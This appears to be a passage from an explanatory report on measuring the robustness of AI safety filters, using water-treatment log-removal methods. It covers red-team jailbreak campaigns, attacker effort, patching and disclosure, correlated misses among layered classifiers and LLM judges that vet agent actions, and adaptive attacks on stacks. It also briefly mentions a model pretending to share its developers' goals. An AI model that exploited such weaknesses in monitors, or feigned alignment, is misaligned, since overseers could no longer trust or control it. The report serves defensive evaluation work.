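*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first example, in which about 183 people actively attacked a prototype for an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Their task was to find one attack that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report appeared to, but only because a software error let users receive up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. This error is comparable to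 a leaking seal in a membrane plant, rather than a hole in the membrane itself.

The researchers then ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against several versions of the system:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model with no safety training | About 16% |
| Model trained to refuse harmful requests | About 14% |
| The same, with a classifier on the input | 2% |
| The same, with classifiers on input and output | 0.5% |

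The two classifiers together reduced successful attacks 28-fold, or 1.4 log. This is good evidence that they stopped attacks that the model's own training did not, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker would succeed. The testers had been attacking the prototype with both classifiers, so the 14% and 2% for the weaker versions come from prompts that weren't designed for those versions. Someone attacking the weaker versions directly would probably do better.

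The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version let through fewer of the same attacks and refused about 1.74% of traffic, but Sharma and colleagues warn that no tester had specifically targeted it.

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues counted serious vulnerabilities instead. They defined one as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Some test campaigns were much larger than others, so they divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries sent.

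The old design, with two classifiers, had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries (0.019 per thousand), while the new design, with one, had 2 in 226,000 (0.009 per thousand). The new design therefore appears about twice as good.

The counts are too small to be sure. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A count of 13 is then consistent with a true average of about 7 to 22, and a count of 2 with about 0.2 to 7. Dividing by the number of queries gives an interval for each rate:

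| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| New design | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

All four intervals overlap. Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, but comparing the rates directly is also inconclusive. If the old and new designs were equally robust, the new one would have 2 or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The same calculation for the old design and the final system gives 15%. Even these figures assume that discoveries are independent, but a tester who finds one vulnerability may soon find a related one.

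The final system's low rate is more impressive because it made few false refusals. It flagged 0.05% of production traffic, whereas the 2025 prototype achieved its robustness by refusing almost half of what people asked.

### Why effort says more than a rate

A failure rate per query depends on how many queries the attacker chooses to send, and collecting more data wouldn't fix this. Suppose one tester finds a vulnerability after 1,000 queries, and another finds the same one after using a script to send 10,000 nearly identical queries. The second tester's rate is ten times lower for the same vulnerability. An attacker also has little reason to care what fraction of attempts fail if failed attempts take little effort and a successful one can be reused.

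Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring the effort an attacker needs for the first success. Ordinary time doesn't work, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. By effort they meant a combination of money, hours, skill and experience. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function is:

R(e) = P(E > e)

This is the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort e. The definition uses the first breach of each vulnerability because many more can follow it with little extra work. Suppose the first success takes 100 hours and each of the next 9,999 takes one minute. The average is 1.6 minutes per success, which greatly understates how hard the filter was to beat.

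Testers spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system and found one serious vulnerability. If attackers find them at a constant rate, the security function is:

R(e) = exp(−e ÷ 1,736)

A person who spends 100 hours then has a 5.6% chance of success. But if 100 people each spend 100 hours, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one succeeds, and if that person shares the result, the other 99 have it too. An effort figure therefore needs to come with an estimate of how many people are likely to try.

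The constant rate is only an assumption. Attackers tend to try their most promising ideas first, so success should become less likely as those ideas run out, but they also learn about the system from their failures. Littlewood and colleagues thought these tendencies might roughly cancel out and called for experiments. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) followed with two experiments on how difficult it is to measure attackers' effort and what they gain from a breach.

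Anthropic's discovery times show some of that difficulty. Four attacks on the old design worked on all eight questions, and the testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each one. Only one attack on the new design worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find. If attacks are found at a constant rate, these times follow an exponential distribution. The four times are then consistent with a true average of 12 to 99 hours, and the single time with an average of 27 to about 3,950 hours. These intervals overlap as well, so measuring effort doesn't remove the problem of small numbers.

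The times also leave out the hours spent by testers who failed. The tester who found the final system's one serious vulnerability spent 30 hours on it, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. The first figure is closer to the time a skilled or lucky individual would need, and the second to the hours someone would have to pay for if they hired a whole team. No one in the programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against either the final system or the earlier two-stage version. However, experts outside the programme did find such attacks on the earlier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

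Effort measures are most convincing when the differences are large. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading systems released six months apart. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biology on the first system, because a publicly known jailbreak worked. The second system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. A 40-fold difference is hard to attribute to luck, even with only one result for each system. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

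Timm and colleagues express effort in dollars. They estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search with their software would cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they report a lower bound, as Filter F's developer did after seeing no misses. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts that bound at more than $14,000 and warns that it is "not a certificate of safety".

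Other evidence on GPT-5.6 supports the warning. Citing OpenAI's system card, the security vendor Penligent reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. The two results are compatible because OpenAI dealt with the reported attacks before release, and FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. But a reader who saw only the $14,000 figure would overestimate how long the safeguards could hold off AISI's experts. AISI's team also got past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

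An effort figure also doesn't measure how much harm follows a success. Littlewood and colleagues wanted to record the attacker's reward for this reason, though they admitted it would be harder to measure than the breach. Anthropic's count of target questions partly addresses this. Someone who needs ten pieces of information, and has an independent 60% chance of getting each, will get all ten only 0.6% of the time. A universal jailbreak removes that protection because the same attack works on most of the questions.

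### Closing a shared hole

Copying also gives the defender an advantage. If many attackers depend on the same hole, the developer can close it for all of them with a single software update to Filter F, whereas a plant operator has to replace worn seals one by one.

The benefit depends on how quickly the hole is fixed. Suppose one person uses a working attack on Filter F on the first day, and the number of uses per day then doubles daily. The filter will have missed 127 of these requests by the end of the first week and 16,383 by the end of the second. Over the same two weeks, it would have about 140 ordinary misses. Fixing the hole a week sooner would therefore prevent far more misses than reducing the ordinary miss rate to zero.

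Developers can fix a problem quickly when someone reports it to them directly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two vulnerabilities that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The center combined them into an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. However, these were partly conventional software flaws, which may be easier to fix than a classifier's errors.

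OpenAI's work with AISI is a closer comparison for a safety filter. Between May and August 2025, AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the two teams met about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers. Others revealed configurations in which harmful material never triggered moderation, which OpenAI fixed by closing the bypass. OpenAI doesn't say how long each fix took.

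VentureBeat reports a larger improvement in tests by the security companies SPLX and NeuralTrust. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time at first, and less than 1% of the time within two weeks of patching. If the later tests reused the original attacks, the drop shows that OpenAI fixed those particular vulnerabilities, but not how the model would respond to new attacks.

That distinction matters because a patch may block one version of an attack and leave a similar one working. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques because they expected developers to have blocked the exact versions in circulation. AISI likewise expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find attacks similar to those OpenAI had dealt with. A developer can respond with a broader patch, but this may increase false refusals, as Anthropic's stricter cybersecurity filter did.

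Developers can also ban attackers' accounts. Toward the end of AISI's work with OpenAI, finding a universal attack involved setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary user who triggered so many flags would probably lose access before finding one. Bans therefore limit how many failed attempts an attacker can make, but they work less well if the attacker can open new accounts or develop the attack on another company's model.

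None of these defences works on a hole the developer doesn't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that researchers often have no good way to report one. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks, and that most of those routes required a confidentiality agreement. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, including evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. We can't tell from one unanswered email how often this happens, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which has an interest in better access for outside testers. But a company that doesn't respond to reports can hardly claim fast patching as a safeguard.

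AISI points out that when anyone can download a model's weights, the developer no longer hosts the model and can't patch the copies people already have. Users can also switch off any separate filter.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. Those times would be useful alongside a miss rate, provided that readers know when the measurement starts. If people share an attack for two weeks before anyone reports it, and the developer then fixes it in one day, the attack has still worked for 15 days. In the example where use doubles daily, Filter F would have missed 32,767 requests by then.

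## Adding up several filters whose misses overlap

Because no single filter catches everything, developers often use several in a row. Water plants do the same with barriers, and engineers add up the barriers' log removal values (LRVs) to get a total. A membrane with an LRV of 4 followed by an ultraviolet lamp with an LRV of 3 has a total LRV of 7. Whether developers can add up AI safety filters in the same way depends on how often the filters miss the same items.

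### What adding log credits assumes

Adding logs is the same as multiplying pass rates. If the membrane lets through one virus in 10,000 and the lamp leaves one in 1,000 able to infect, one in 10 million gets past both. This is correct if the viruses that pass the membrane are as vulnerable to the lamp as any others. If they tend to withstand ultraviolet light better, more than one in 10 million will get through.

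The total can also be wrong if both barriers tend to perform badly at the same time. Tchobanoglous, Kenny and colleagues note in *Establishing log reduction values for wastewater treatment processes* that US drinking water rules add credits on the assumption that every process operates independently.

An example from a wastewater plant shows when log removals can safely be added. Biological treatment removed an average of 2.52 log of the parasite Giardia, and filtration removed 1.11 log of what was left. The sum, 3.63 log, matches the 3.64 log measured across both processes, apart from rounding. The figures must add up because the one for filtration covers only the organisms that survived biological treatment.

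California proposed setting each process's official credit at its fifth percentile, the level the process exceeds 95% of the time. The two credits were 2.35 and 0.58, for a total of 2.93, while the fifth percentile for both processes together was 3.15. Adding the credits was slightly too cautious here because it in effect assumes that both processes perform poorly at the same time.

A developer can avoid assuming that two filters miss items independently by measuring the second filter only on harmful items that the first one missed. Multiplying the two miss rates then gives the correct combined miss rate, however much the filters' misses overlap. A developer who measures each filter on the full set of harmful items also needs to know the overlap to calculate the combined rate.

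### How California allows for shared failures

California's rules for turning wastewater directly into drinking water depend heavily on adding credits. The State Water Board adopted them in December 2023, and they took effect in October 2024, according to its *Direct Potable Reuse Regulations (SBDDW-23-001)*. A plant's credits must add up to at least 20 log for viruses, 14 for Giardia and 15 for Cryptosporidium.

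Nobody could confirm a 20 log reduction by testing the finished water. If the wastewater contained 100,000 viruses per litre, one virus would remain in every 1,000 cubic kilometres. One public commenter proposed that the state instead set water quality targets and let plants meet them however they liked, perhaps with a single foolproof technology. The State Water Board's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2024) rejected this because the lowest pathogen levels that tests can detect are far above safe levels.

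The regulations therefore include protections in case the barriers are not fully independent. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Pathogen Control*, a plant needs at least four processes for each pathogen, each worth at least 1 log, and no process can count for more than 6. The processes must include a membrane, a chemical treatment and ultraviolet light, unless the state has approved an alternative reviewed by an expert panel. An organism that withstands one of these three processes is not especially likely to withstand the others.

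The 20-log requirement for viruses also includes a safety margin. According to the EPA, regulators added 4 log to a basic requirement of 16. The State Water Board's Division of Drinking Water (2022) derived the extra 4 from a critical failure scenario. A plant running at exactly 20 log can lose a 4-log process completely and still meet the basic requirement. If it loses a 6-log process, it falls to 14 log, and its control system must automatically stop delivering water.

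Engineers had recognised the problem long before. The National Research Council's *Issues in Potable Reuse* (1998) recommended "multiple, independent barriers". In *Frameworks for assessing reliability of multiple, independent barriers in potable water reuse* (1998), Haas and Trussell proposed two formal ways to assess such systems and concluded that either would need much more information about how processes fail and how often they reach a given level of performance. Later studies collected data at full scale. For example, in *Reliability of pathogen control in direct potable reuse* (2017), Pecson, Triolo and colleagues evaluated a system that could treat a million gallons a day.

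### The joint miss rate of two filters

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful items that every filter in a stack lets through. Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two filters, and let r now be the correlation between their misses on the same items. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

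The joint miss rate of two filters is p₁p₂, the rate if their misses were independent, plus the covariance of their misses. The covariance is the correlation r multiplied by the two standard deviations. If each filter misses 10% of harmful items, the product of the standard deviations is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 1% if r is 0, 5.5% if r is 0.5, and 10% if r is 1.

Much smaller correlations matter when one filter is far better than the other. Suppose Filter F misses 0.1% of harmful requests and its developer adds a filter that misses 10%:

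| r | Joint miss rate | LRV of the pair | Gain over Filter F alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010% | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.029% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.057% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.095 | 0.100% | 3.0 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.05 removes about three quarters of the benefit here, although a correlation that small is usually considered negligible. The highest possible correlation is 0.095, and at that value the new filter catches nothing that Filter F misses.

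We can't tell from Filter F's test which row applies, because the test produced no misses to try the new filter on. Running the same 3,000 trials through both filters would again produce no misses, and the upper bound would still be 0.1%. If the 0.5% of harmful traffic that bypasses Filter F also bypasses the new filter, total passage will be at least 0.5% whatever the test result.

### An experiment with one rule layer and four model judges

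Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between five filters that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before the agent takes them. The test included 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. One filter was a rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns. The other four were "judges", general-purpose chat models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three Anthropic models) that read each proposed action and gave a verdict. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the filters.

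| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate | LRV of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.9 |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |

A judge with a 10.5% miss rate has an LRV of 0.98. An independent second judge would have added 0.98, but the real one added only 0.31. Adding the rule layer to a judge raised the LRV by 0.92. The joint-miss formula gives a correlation between misses, r, of about 0.43 for the two judges and a very slightly negative r for the rule layer and the judge.

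The result for the rule layer is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only seven joint misses. The 95% interval for that pair's joint miss rate is about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice what independence predicts. Yang also tested whether the overlap was small enough to treat the rule layer and each judge as independent, and none of the four pairs passed. The study therefore didn't detect more overlap than independence predicts, but it didn't rule it out either.

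Yang summarises each stack as a number of equivalent layers. This is the number of independent filters, all with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the measured joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the filters' own miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) is 1.3, so together they counted as 1.3 independent filters. Across all the pairs, two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.6 filters, and the rule layer plus a judge counted as 1.8 to 2.1. The three Anthropic judges together counted as about 1.5.

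Using judges from different companies made little difference. GPT-5.5 paired with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was equivalent to 1.3 to 1.4 layers, within the range for the other pairs. California's rule on mechanisms would probably treat all these judges as one mechanism, and Yang's results suggest that this would be sensible.

The number of equivalent layers measures how much the filters' misses overlap, not how strong the filters are. A filter can be independent of its partner and still block almost nothing. The rule layer missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a collection involving cloud systems, which its patterns weren't written for.

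### Why a better filter may add nothing

Yang tested an extra set of rules for cloud systems that caught 19 more harmful actions, reducing the rule layer's miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. The extra rules added nothing to a stack with three judges, because any three of the judges would already have stopped all 19. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions but still caught a few that three judges had missed.

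A developer choosing a second filter therefore learns more from how many of the existing filter's misses the new one catches than from the accuracy figure in its documentation, which is a poor guide.

The results also depended on how Yang counted actions that a filter referred to a human. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If referrals count as catches, it missed 1.4% and was easily the best judge. If they count as misses, it missed 9.8%, which is ordinary. Yang lists five conclusions that reversed with this choice, and counting referrals as catches favoured GPT-5.5 in all five. "Reversed" is a little strong for some of them. For example, adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge caught 21 more harmful actions under one definition and 13 more under the other.

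The right definition depends on whether someone reviews the referrals and stops the harmful ones. The study had no human reviewers, so it couldn't settle the question. A developer whose filter refers cases to people should publish the miss rate under both definitions, or measure how many harmful referrals the reviewers stop.

Yang also found in the logs that the older Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 50 of the 112 batches of requests meant for Claude Opus 5, one of the judges. For 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had replied. The older model judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud collection but only 32% of those in another collection, so the effect of the switch could easily have been mistaken for a difference between the collections. Yang had planned to discard batches from the less common version, but that would have left only 279 of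 the 560 harmful actions, so the main results include both versions. If a filter relies on another company's model, its developer needs to record which version answers each request, or test results may not apply to the filter in use.

All three main collections came from Yang's own project, which had used some of the material to improve the rules. Yang therefore also tried the filters on 558 risky pieces of code that another team had collected. Every filter missed most of them, and when a rule layer was paired with a judge, the combined miss rate was only about halfway between what complete overlap and independence would give. The near-perfect multiplication of miss rates in the main results may not hold for harder material, or against an attacker who knows the rules and can write actions that none of them match.

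### How shared difficulty causes shared misses

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams each write a version of the same program. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

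Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already shown that this can happen even if the teams never communicate, simply because some inputs are hard for everyone. Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the chances that two filters miss a particular item x, and suppose that they fail independently on each item. Averaged over all items:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of p₁(x) and p₂(x)

The covariance is positive if the items that are hard for one filter also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of items overall. Each has a hard tenth of the items, of which it misses 70%, and it misses 1 in 30 of the rest:

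| Which items are hard | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| The same tenth for both filters | 5.0% |
| A different tenth for each filter | 0.6% |
| No hard items, with a 10% chance of a miss on every item | 1.0% |

When the same items are hard for all the filters, the joint miss rate is close to the 5.2% that Yang measured for two judges, even though the filters in this example share no flaw. The filters jointly miss fewer items than independent ones would if different items are hard for each. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller made this point about software in 1989, arguing that if teams had to use different methods, their programs could in principle fail together less often than independent programs would. This is a good reason to combine a model with a filter that works quite differently, such as a list of rules.

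Yang estimated that difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending mainly on which other filters Yang used to identify difficult actions. The rest may come from a flaw the judges share, or from difficulty the measurement missed.

Ghanem argues that AI models' failures are likely to overlap more than those of human teams because the models often learn from the same data. Two 2026 studies he cites repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial overlap in their failures. He presents as a hypothesis the wider claim that models which write, defend and attack software will all have the same blind spots.

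### Three questions about a stack under attack

Yang's test used a fixed set of actions. When an attacker adapts to each safeguard, even the meaning of "missing the same things" becomes unclear. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people tend to confuse:

- Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, using a new wording for each one?
- Do two safeguards miss exactly the same input?
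- How often does an attacker beat the whole stack?

How much two safeguards' misses overlap depends on whether we count requests or inputs. Suppose an attacker can get all of 100 harmful requests past each of two safeguards separately, but every wording that beats one would fail against the other. The misses overlap completely if we count requests and not at all if we count inputs. The joint-miss formula requires the count by input. Even that count wouldn't predict how the whole stack performs, because the attacker can look for wordings that beat every layer at once, and some layers change what the later ones receive.

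Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to answer all three questions with seven safeguards, 100 harmful requests and an automated attack. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. For the question about requests, they compared the safeguards in pairs. One safeguard, a separate classifier called a guard model, blocked nearly everything, so pairs that included it revealed little. Among the other six, the pairwise correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

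The control makes these correlations less convincing as signs of shared weakness. When the researchers ran the same attack several times on the model with no safeguards, the correlation between runs averaged 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was distinguishable from that level. Much of the correlation arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. When the researchers allowed for this, the average fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

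The experiment couldn't establish whether any pair of safeguards shared a weakness beyond what the requests and the attack would produce on their own, so its null result doesn't show that the safeguards were independent.

The same control also helped with the question about inputs. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1.0 across 800 attack inputs, but only because neither blocked any of them. A developer who saw the correlation without the control might conclude that the two shared a blind spot, when neither was doing anything.

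For the third question, the researchers attacked complete stacks of safeguards. They first estimated the attacks' success rate against a stack of the six weaker safeguards by counting the requests that had got past all six when each was tested separately. The estimate was 47%, but 57% of attacks on the assembled stack succeeded. The estimates for all four pairs they tested were also too low. The best of the six safeguards let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five gained less than 0.1 log of reduction.

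The guard model, the stack's best layer, let through 3% of requests under the main attack and 19% under another that made about a thirtieth as many attempts. A developer who had tested only the main attack would have greatly overestimated how well the guard model worked.

Vicuna-7B is far weaker than current commercial models, and most of the safeguards barely worked on it. On a second model that refused more readily, the attack succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison of safeguard pairs. The method is therefore least informative about strong safeguards, which developers most want to assess. But the warning against estimating a stack's failure rate from its parts seems likely to apply more widely, because any attacker who can reach the stack can adapt to all of it.

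### Failures shared by alignment methods

The same reasoning applies to methods for training AI systems to be safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that ten independent methods, each with a 10% chance of failure, would have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together. If their failures coincided completely, that chance would be 10%.

They checked seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might make a method fail. Three relatively cheap methods had almost the same weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI model, and training a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' goals, or if checking an answer was little easier than producing it.

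Other combinations looked better. One method has two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and another finds and alters the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judged that these two had only one definite weakness in common, that safe behaviour learned in training might not carry over to new situations. Six of the seven methods had that weakness.

Dung and Mai's comparison was theoretical, and they describe it as exploratory. They listed conditions under which each method might fail but didn't measure how often it would. Two methods that share only one weakness could fail together more often than two that share five, if the one condition is common and the five are rare. The comparison is more useful for deciding which combinations to test than for estimating risk.

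### What an overlapping layer still adds

A second filter that overlaps with the first can still be worth having. The reduction in the miss rate is:

reduction = first filter's miss rate × share of its misses that the second filter catches

This is above zero whenever the second filter catches anything the first missed. In Yang's experiment, one judge missed 59 harmful actions and another caught 30 of them, or about half. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

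The gain from combining filters can disappear when an attacker adapts to the combination. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

An extra layer also tends to increase false refusals, because a harmless request has to get past every filter. When the seven safeguards in that experiment were tested separately on 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one safeguard. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The requests were deliberately difficult, and the model refused 8% of them with no safeguards at all, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Still, a developer who adds a layer needs to measure both false refusals and misses on the full stack.

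## Turning a miss rate into an expected number of harmful outputs

A company can't estimate how many harmful outputs to expect from a miss rate alone, even a well-measured one, because the number also depends on how many harmful requests arrive. Water regulators face the same problem, so they decide how much removal a plant needs only after someone has measured how contaminated its source water is.

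### Dirtier source water needs more removal

Many US water treatment plants must count Cryptosporidium oocysts, the tough-walled form in which the parasite survives in water, in their source water. eCFR's *Bin classification for filtered systems* sorts these plants into four bins by their average count. Each bin has a minimum for total treatment, which counts both the oocysts that disinfection kills and those that filters remove.

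| Bin | Average oocysts per litre of source water | Total removal required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.075 | 2.0 log |
| 2 | 0.075 to below 1.0 | 4.0 log |
| 3 | 1.0 to below 3.0 | 5.0 log |
| 4 | 3.0 or more | 5.5 log |

The federal rule requires no additional treatment for plants in Bin 1. The figure of 2 log comes from Texas's version of the table, *30 TAC §290.111(c)(3)(B)*, in the Texas Register.

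The required removal rises faster than the contamination. Water with 3 oocysts per litre is 40 times as contaminated as water at the top of Bin 1, but it needs 3.5 log more removal, a factor of about 3,200. If a plant treating each source just met its minimum, the one with the dirtier source would deliver cleaner water. The real gap is probably smaller, because Texas credits a full conventional filtration plant with 3 log, which is more than Bin 1 requires.

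The rule also requires more caution when data are sparse. A plant with at least 48 samples uses the average of all of them, but one with 24 to 47 must use the average from its worst 12 consecutive months. Plants monitor again in a second round, and the state can require more treatment if changes in the watershed could add contamination.

An AI developer could likewise measure how many harmful requests it receives before deciding how good its filter needs to be. A service that receives ten times as many harmful requests as another needs one more log of removal to let the same number through. The developer would need to measure again after releasing a more capable model, because it might attract more people with harmful aims.

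### From source water to a tolerable yearly risk

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses quantitative microbial risk assessment to work out how much removal is enough. The calculation follows organisms from the source to the people who drink them. WHO's guide for water managers, *Quantitative Microbial Risk Assessment*, divides the work into defining the problem, estimating exposure, estimating health effects, and combining the two estimates into a risk.

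WHO's *Guidelines for Drinking-water Quality* gives a worked example for a river with 10 Cryptosporidium organisms per litre:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration after treatment | 10 ÷ 10^5.89 | 0.000013 per litre |
| Daily dose | × 1 litre of unboiled water | 0.000013 organisms |
| Chance of infection per day | × 0.2 per organism | 0.0000026 |
| Chance of infection per year | × 365 | 0.00095 |
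| Chance of illness per year | × 0.7 per infection | 0.00067, or 1 in 1,500 |
| Healthy life lost per year | × 0.0015 DALYs per case | 0.000001 DALYs |

A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is one lost year of healthy life. WHO's reference level is a millionth of a DALY per person per year, which is about half a minute. Engineers work backwards from the tolerable loss to the removal required, which is how they get the 5.89 log.

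Severity changes the required reduction as much as contamination does. For rotavirus, at the same concentration in the river, the example requires a 5.96 log reduction in high-income countries and 7.96 log in low-income ones. A thousand cases cause about 14 DALYs in high-income countries, where children can reach a hospital, and 480 in low-income countries, where many can't, which accounts for 1.5 log of the difference. The rest is because a larger share of the population in low-income countries is young enough to be susceptible (17% against 6%).

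The tolerable level of risk is above zero. Guidance from the Government of Canada acknowledges that water of acceptable quality still carries an extremely low risk of illness.

### The same chain for an AI service

The corresponding calculation for a safety filter is:

expected harm = requests × share that are harmful × share that get through × severity

The first three terms give the expected number of harmful outputs. Filter F's service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day, so the filter would let through 10 a day at a miss rate of 0.1%. Both the 0.1% and the 10 are upper bounds if the trials were independent. The 0.5% of harmful requests that bypass the filter add 50 more a day. If the model itself refused nine in ten of those, for example, the bypass would add only 5 harmful outputs.

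The same calculation can be used to find how well a filter must perform to keep harmful outputs to an acceptable number. At 10,000 harmful requests a day, the service receives 3.65 million a year. If its operator would accept one harmful output a year, the filter would need to achieve 6.6 log with no bypass, but Filter F's test supports 3.0 log at best.

An expected count isn't a probability, though people sometimes treat it as one. If a filter misses one harmful request in a million, a million independent requests give an expected count of exactly 1. The chance of at least one miss is:

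1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63%

The other 37% of the time, no harmful outputs get through. The average is still 1 because there is a 26% chance of two or more.

| Expected number of misses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of harmful outputs is nearly equal to the probability of at least one when the expected number is well below 1. Angell and colleagues treat the two as equal in an example with a million queries a day, but the expected number there is 1, too high for this shortcut to work. The row for 3 corresponds to the rule of three, because an expected number of 3 leaves about a 5% chance of no harmful outputs.

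All these probabilities assume independent requests, so they don't hold when attackers copy one another.

### The terms that are poorly known

A company knows exactly how many requests it receives, but the share that are harmful is much less certain, and AI companies publish few figures on it. OpenAI's harassment estimate covers what the model writes, and Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.05% covers what the filter flags, so neither gives the share of requests that are harmful.

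An audit of delivered outputs gives a company a better estimate, but it works less well for the rarest harms. OpenAI's deployment simulation method estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it will have in use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this method loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

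Errors in the terms multiply. If the harmful share could be wrong by a factor of 3 and the miss rate by a factor of 10, the expected count could be wrong by a factor of 30. WHO has the same difficulty. Its example uses a single value for each term, but it recommends using ranges where the data exist. Changing how much unboiled water people drink from a quarter of a litre a day to two litres raises the required removal of Cryptosporidium by 0.9 log.

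The last term, severity, is the least certain. Scientists have given healthy volunteers known doses of a pathogen to estimate the chance that a single organism causes an infection. No comparable experiment has measured how often people who receive a harmful answer use it, or how much harm they could have done without it.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A further problem is that the few prompts most likely to produce harm may be too rare to appear in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict how dangerous those prompts would be from the ones that did appear. Their method uses each prompt's harm probability, which is informative even if every answer in the test was harmless. It has five steps:

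1. Estimate the harm probability, p, of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about 1 prompt in 1,000 should reach the highest of them and about 1 in 100 the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithms of the fractions of prompts that reach them.
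5. Extend the line to 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest values drawn from many distributions follow one of three patterns, one of which produces a straight line on this scale.

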